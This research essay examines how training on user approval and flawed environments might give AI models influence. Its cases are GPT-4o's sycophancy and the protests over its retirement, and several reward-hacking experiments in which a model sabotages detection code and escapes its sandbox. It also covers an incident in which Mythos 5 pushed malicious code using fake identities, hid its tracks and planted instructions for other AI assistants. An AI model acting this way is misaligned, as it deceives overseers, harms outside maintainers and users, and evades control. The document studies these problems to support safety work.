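The most direct evidence on whether people approve of an AI's influence concerns influence over people, and it is mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often expressions of regret,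 that users had already acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgments against their own values.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would reproduce the users' preference. They wrote 360 prompts that invited this kind of answer, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used one of Anthropic's standard reward models to pick the best. Stronger selection barely changed the share of such replies. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the results suggest that the correlation was present in users' ratings and nearly absent from a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A company that trained directly on users' thumbs-up ratings would have less protection against such replies.

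## GPT-4o, a model trained partly on user ratings and defended by its users

User ratings have also shaped ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, updated it several times, and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o that August, users protested until the company restored it. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but it doesn't measure whether such replies will make the user reluctant to give up the model.

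### The April 2025 update

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a more detailed explanation of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored GPT-4o's replies on correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether they fitted the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users liked them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the user ratings probably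 made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

A small shift in weight from the primary signal to user ratings can make training favor flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery loses 0.4 points overall. If the primary signal has 60%, flattery gains 0.2 points. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the 80% weighting divides the odds of a flattering reply by about 55, and the 60% weighting multiplies them by about seven.

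OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, showed no problems, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Research on emotional reliance was under way but was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users given the new version seemed to like it.

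*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. The winning version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. User approval could therefore favour this behaviour both in the training reward and in the choice of which version to release.

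Some expert testers had doubts. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The company had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

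The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. They soon complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, from late March. That version was also too sycophantic according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said so of "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

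OpenAI removed a blatant form of flattery and kept a milder one. This resembles the argument's prediction about oversight, but the milder form came first, so it was not the model's adaptation to any correction.

### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that users got no transition period. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, Altman promised to restore the model for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan and to watch usage before deciding how long to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that all paying users could select it again by 12 August, and that Altman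 had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the later stages of the dispute, which continued under the hashtag #keep4o. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

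On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, that could be several hundred thousand people. Campaigners objected that the figure understated demand, because ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5 and free users could not choose GPT-4o.

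This protest drew more posts than the one in August, but OpenAI went ahead. Business customers kept the model inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters at the end of February, and a petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. Some campaigners now ask only that OpenAI publish the model's weights or promise not to delete them. Outside developers can still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027.

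### How attached people were

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, in 13% they described depending on it for work or other tasks, and in 6% they did both. Some users had named their chatbot and mourned it as a friend. The posts came from only 381 accounts and used a campaign's hashtag, so the people who wrote them are hardly typical users.

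Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. (A post could count towards two reasons.)

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect because they are rare. The estimate also doesn't measure attachment to GPT-4o, since it dates from after GPT-5 had become the default.

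An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because heavy use harms people, or because lonely or distressed people use chatbots more.

### Whether the model gained influence

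GPT-4o's popularity affected both its own availability and later models. OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT, but restored it for another six months after users objected. OpenAI also wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". Influence over future training is one of the forms of influence defined at the start, although here it was over the training of GPT-4o's successors.

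This could matter for safety, because an overseer might need to withdraw a model that its users love. One researcher, cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), warned that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its retirement. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o in August because of a dangerous flaw, many of the same people would presumably have protested, and the company would have faced the same risk of losing subscribers.

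On the other hand, customers often object when a company discontinues something they like, and nobody concludes that the product has gained power. OpenAI made every decision about GPT-4o, restoring it when paying customers complained, then retiring it despite a bigger protest once the company had replacements and few people still chose it. Any influence the model had was temporary and depended on its commercial value. No published evidence suggests that GPT-4o tried to make people defend it or had any aims for its own future.

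Users also had reasons for defending GPT-4o that were unrelated to flattery. One Reddit user, quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), had relied on it for sharp critiques of fiction and found that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. Losing the choice of model also angered people. Lai found that about half of the posts that described the change as forced also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others, though only 31 posts used such strong language. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capability. Wu's figures make it hard to accept grief as the whole explanation.

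The case therefore shows that a model can gain some influence through its users without seeking it. This is a weak form of influence, and the model gained part of it by doing useful work. It is harder to tell whether training on approval selected for that influence.

### What would show that ratings caused the attachment

Under the covariance rule, replies that deepen attachment would spread if they tended to earn above-average ratings. A warm reply can earn a thumbs-up in March and contribute to a protest in August without the model representing the later protest. Williams and colleagues had already used simulated users to show how far a chatbot can go to please people who reward it.

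GPT-4o's user ratings are only loosely linked to the protests. OpenAI has confirmed that it used an extra training signal from thumbs-up ratings for the April update, but that version was in use for less than a week, and the people who protested in August had become attached to other versions. In its first account, OpenAI said that it uses such ratings to teach its models in general, so they may have shaped those versions too, but it has not published how much weight they had.

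People can also grow attached to chatbots for other reasons. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, users were falling in love with companions in Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, its memory carried details between conversations, and many people had built working habits around it. Familiarity might have produced much of the loyalty even if the ratings had rewarded only correct answers.

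Researchers could separate these causes by training two versions from the same starting model, one with the user-rating signal and one without it. They would randomly assign people to a version for several months and measure how much each group relied on the model, whether it displaced other relationships, how strongly people resisted losing it, and how useful it was to them. If people found the version trained on ratings harder to give up, although it helped them no more than the other, the ratings would be the likely cause.

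OpenAI's A/B tests used random assignment, but the update changed several things at once, and a short test cannot show what happens over months. HH did well partly because people returned to it daily, and attachment is one reason to return. The results may therefore hint that choosing releases by return rates could select for attachment, even if no individual reply was rated higher for fostering it.

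Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users tended to approve of conversations in which they handed over personal decisions, which is some indirect evidence that ratings matter. Training can also change how a model responds to reliance. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations involving reliance, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That comparison doesn't show what made GPT-4o's replies worse, and the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time across the mental health tests.

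The case clearly meets the third of the eight conditions, because OpenAI didn't measure the slow effects on users when it approved releases. It partly meets the first, because users' attachment kept the model available for longer and affected its successors. It doesn't meet the second, because OpenAI discouraged flattery but its evaluators saw no power-seeking that they could punish.

It is not known whether the fourth, fifth and sixth conditions hold for attachment, because nobody has published how often GPT-4o's replies fostered it during training, whether those replies scored higher, or whether training made them more common. The evidence is better for sycophancy, which increased after the April changes, but OpenAI changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of the ratings. There is no sign that GPT-4o had the ability to predict detection or the lasting aims that the last two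 conditions describe.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

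In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, an automated grader rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the version released in August. These tests address part of the blind spot, but grading replies is only an indirect measure of how months of use affect someone. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but has so far concentrated on self-harm and harm to others.

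By then the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Families have sued OpenAI, and in October 2026 eight state attorneys general also announced lawsuits, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. These cases concern harm to users rather than the model's influence over the company.

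The commercial pressure behind the April decision remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If OpenAI judges updates by daily users, it could still favour versions that people find hard to stop using, even if it no longer trains on thumbs-up ratings.

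## What the training of agents in 2025 and 2026 leaves unseen

Whatever influence GPT-4o had came through the people it talked to. Developers now also train models as agents that write code, run commands and use online services, sometimes for many hours at a time. An agent can gain access or control directly, and whether training rewards this depends on what the training tasks contain.

### What a training task would have to contain

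Direct selection needs a task that offers something worth gaining, a way to gain it that the scoring misses, and a payoff that training can reinforce. Reports from Anthropic, the developer that has published most about faults in its own training, give some idea of how common each ingredient is:

| Ingredient | In the office example | In reported training |
|---|---|---|
| Something worth gaining | The whole shared drive | Control over tests and graders, but rarely over outside systems |
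| A way to gain it that the scoring misses | Automatic approval of the request | Loopholes in the tasks, some of which reviewers waved through |
| A payoff | A better report | Full marks for a false pass |

The best source is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (tasks with their simulated computers and scoring) faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from exploitable scoring to tasks that didn't work. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

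Exploitable scoring leads to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing two such habits. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic caught both habits because they were easy to see in the model's output.

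Most reward hacks gain an agent nothing but a higher score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a grader's preferences from hacks that alter the environment, for instance by rewriting the tests or the logs. The second kind gives an agent some control over its environment, but Anthropic typically trains its models in isolated sandboxes, so that control is of little use after the task ends.

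Agents seem to gain access outside the sandbox only rarely. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs that a model had reached the internet. It found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems, all in cybersecurity evaluations, and nothing as severe in training. But a search for break-ins would probably miss an agent that just took a few more permissions than it needed.

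Of the conditions needed for training to select for hidden influence, the rarest is that the influence earns reward. None of the faults in Anthropic's August account involves access that a model gained in one task and used to score better in another. Even if that happened, ordinary reinforcement learning credits a reward to the actions in the same episode, so it would reinforce using the access more than acquiring it. Direct selection therefore requires influence to raise reward soon after the model gains it.

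When exploiting a loophole raises a model's reward, training can quickly make the model do it more often. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which small models worked on programming problems whose scoring had a known flaw, and noted the step at which half of a model's attempts exploited it. Models that exploited the flaw more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner, and the same starting model could reach it early or late depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem.

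Hacking took over sooner when models made more attempts at each problem. One likely reason is that training can only reinforce a hack that occurs. If a model hacks once in a hundred attempts, 16 attempts at a problem have about a 15% chance of including a hack, and 64 attempts have about a 47% chance. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to their runs and used it to choose a better order of problems, and the models then trained almost twice as long before hacking took over. So the covariance rule gives the direction of change, but whether a rare behaviour becomes established depends a lot on the details of training.

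### Chat feedback that did not reach agent tasks

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how reward hacking affects the rest of a model's behaviour. They took a model that had learned only to predict text and told it about several ways to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. One trick stops the test program early with the code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these tricks worked there.

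The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its programming scores. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned with the developers. When they had it work as a coding agent on a safety research project, it tried in 12% of runs to sabotage the code in ways that would make cheating harder to detect, although nobody had rewarded it for either behaviour.

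The sabotage comes closest to influence in the sense used here, because a model that weakens the tool for detecting its cheating gains some control over what later training will punish. However, the sabotage happened in a test, and no later training relied on the weakened tool.

The researchers then gave the model standard RLHF safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like questions but still misbehaved in agent tasks, so an overseer who checked only the chats would have thought the problem was solved. This is the closest any experiment so far has come to testing feedback that covers only part of what a model does.

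The chat feedback neither rewarded nor corrected misbehaviour in agent tasks, so this part of the experiment looks more like neutral survival than direct selection. The model was not necessarily hiding anything, since it might have learned one set of habits for conversations and another for agent tasks.

Three remedies helped. When the researchers prevented the cheating, the wider misbehaviour did not develop. More varied safety training, with situations closer to agent work, improved the model's conduct in agent tasks. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, gave the model permission to cheat during training. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

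That last result bears on the dispute between Cotra and her commenter about whether a model learns to pursue reward in general or only learns its raters' separate mistakes. The model's misconduct spread well beyond the tricks it had practised, which favours Cotra. But if it had spread because the model now pursued reward by any means, a sentence permitting it to cheat should have made little difference, since the model earned the same reward in the same way. The sentence did make a difference, apparently because it changed what kind of act the model took cheating to be.

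A later experiment at Anthropic looks more like Cotra's story. The company trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. The resulting model had a strong drive for high scores. In simulations it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. In both experiments, flawed tasks made up a larger share of the training than they normally do, so the results show what reward hacking can do to a model but not how much it has affected the models people use.

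### Mythos 5 and a stranger's software project

In July 2026 an agent did try to gain control over something real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. As was its normal practice, AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

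In the worst of them, Mythos 5 searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that matched the theme of the exercise and chose a small open-source project. It submitted a change containing malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and pressed for approval through several fake identities it created. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also planted instructions meant to trick other people's AI coding assistants.

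A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. If the maintainer had accepted it, Mythos 5 could have run its own code on the computers of people who used the software. The first condition is only partly met, because the agent gained some accounts and had its code considered but gained no control over the project.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub that invited other agents on the same exercise to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Agents in later runs found and used them. Isolated training tasks don't offer gains that outlast the run, but a training task with an open internet connection could.

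Mythos 5 hid its purpose from the maintainer but not from AISI, whose own records contained its commands and reasoning. Nobody was reading those records as the agent worked, and AISI found out when its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving its systems. For the argument about hidden influence, this was the simplest kind of blind spot, because overseers can close it by paying more attention to the records they already have.

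The exercise also encouraged the agents to misbehave. In some runs a faulty prompt led them to think that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the misbehaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### What the replays showed

During the exercise, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" who were part of the simulation. If it sincerely believed this, the incident resulted from a factual mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether it did by replaying the episode with a simulated internet.

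Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or stopped to ask it about the situation.

With about four added facts about the victim, Mythos 5 more often than not described the attack as harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. Even with all 16 facts, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a direct order, in a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

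Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was planted, though many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes cited the year the clock showed, 2026, which was correct. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this *motivated reasoning* and think the likely motive was finishing the task.

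Mythos 5 was not the only model whose actions conflicted with its answers. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models.

This is a problem for anyone who tests models by questioning them. A model may reason differently when a question directs its attention to harm, so the finding doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew better and lied. Anthropic found one hint of dishonesty in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on a public site. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This is some evidence for the seventh condition, that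 a policy acts differently depending on who would notice, but it concerns what the model said afterwards, not how it chose its actions.

### Why the newer models' better record is hard to read

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented, fully simulated scenarios of the same type. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it usually gave when it did not.

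| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Usual reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

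The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone through with it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found more attack activity from that model than from either of the earlier OpenAI models. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it's hard to say what it would do on the real internet.

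Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better and gave better reasons, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test.

Anthropic's own audits show the same trend. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company's investigators linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed those choices. If it made the models more careful, they are less careful elsewhere than the audits suggest.

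### What is known about the cause in training

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Under the covariance rule, this could happen if a model uses convenient reasoning to get past an obstacle and then completes the task. The grader sees a completed task, and the habit becomes more common. The researchers call their evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about the training.

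Anthropic did have that information, and it found no single root cause for the incidents it investigated. It found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which fits neutral survival better than direct selection. Anthropic still suspects that flawed environments contributed to the summer's incidents. That suspicion is compatible with the steady rate if reward hacking made the model more reckless in general without teaching it this kind of reasoning.

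Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 sought influence for its own sake. It targeted the software project to try to solve the exercise, and no report describes an aim that lasted beyond the task. This case does not meet the eighth condition, and no other experiment or product has met it so far.

### How far good conduct carries over

If training can't cover everything an agent does, much depends on how well it generalises to situations it leaves out. The most encouraging result comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma, so the training had generalised to some extent. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about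 the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but did not improve results in separate audits.

This suggests that the content of the training matters more than how closely it matches the situation of concern. Anthropic's work on the incidents also suggests this, because adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test the models had not trained on.

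By contrast, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow settings. Both can be right, because Lindsey is giving an informed overall impression and Kutasov and colleagues' result is a measurement on particular tests. In a single project, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that chat training changed behaviour only in chats, while more varied training had broader effects.

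Developers do catch some faults before release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Going beyond an authorised task is quite close to the office assistant's habit, so this counts against the idea that such faults always go undetected. How much it counts depends on what OpenAI did next. If it found the cause and removed it, its tests worked as they should. If it only trained a successor until the tests found no faults, the result may only mean that the model has got better at passing, which is the problem Redwood Research describes with fitness-seekers.

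Monitoring is a second safeguard, but a bad argument can mislead a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and a model trained against a monitor may learn to evade it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all contexts, and that the expected harm from misalignment limited to certain contexts is low. It lists as a limitation that context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".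 Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.
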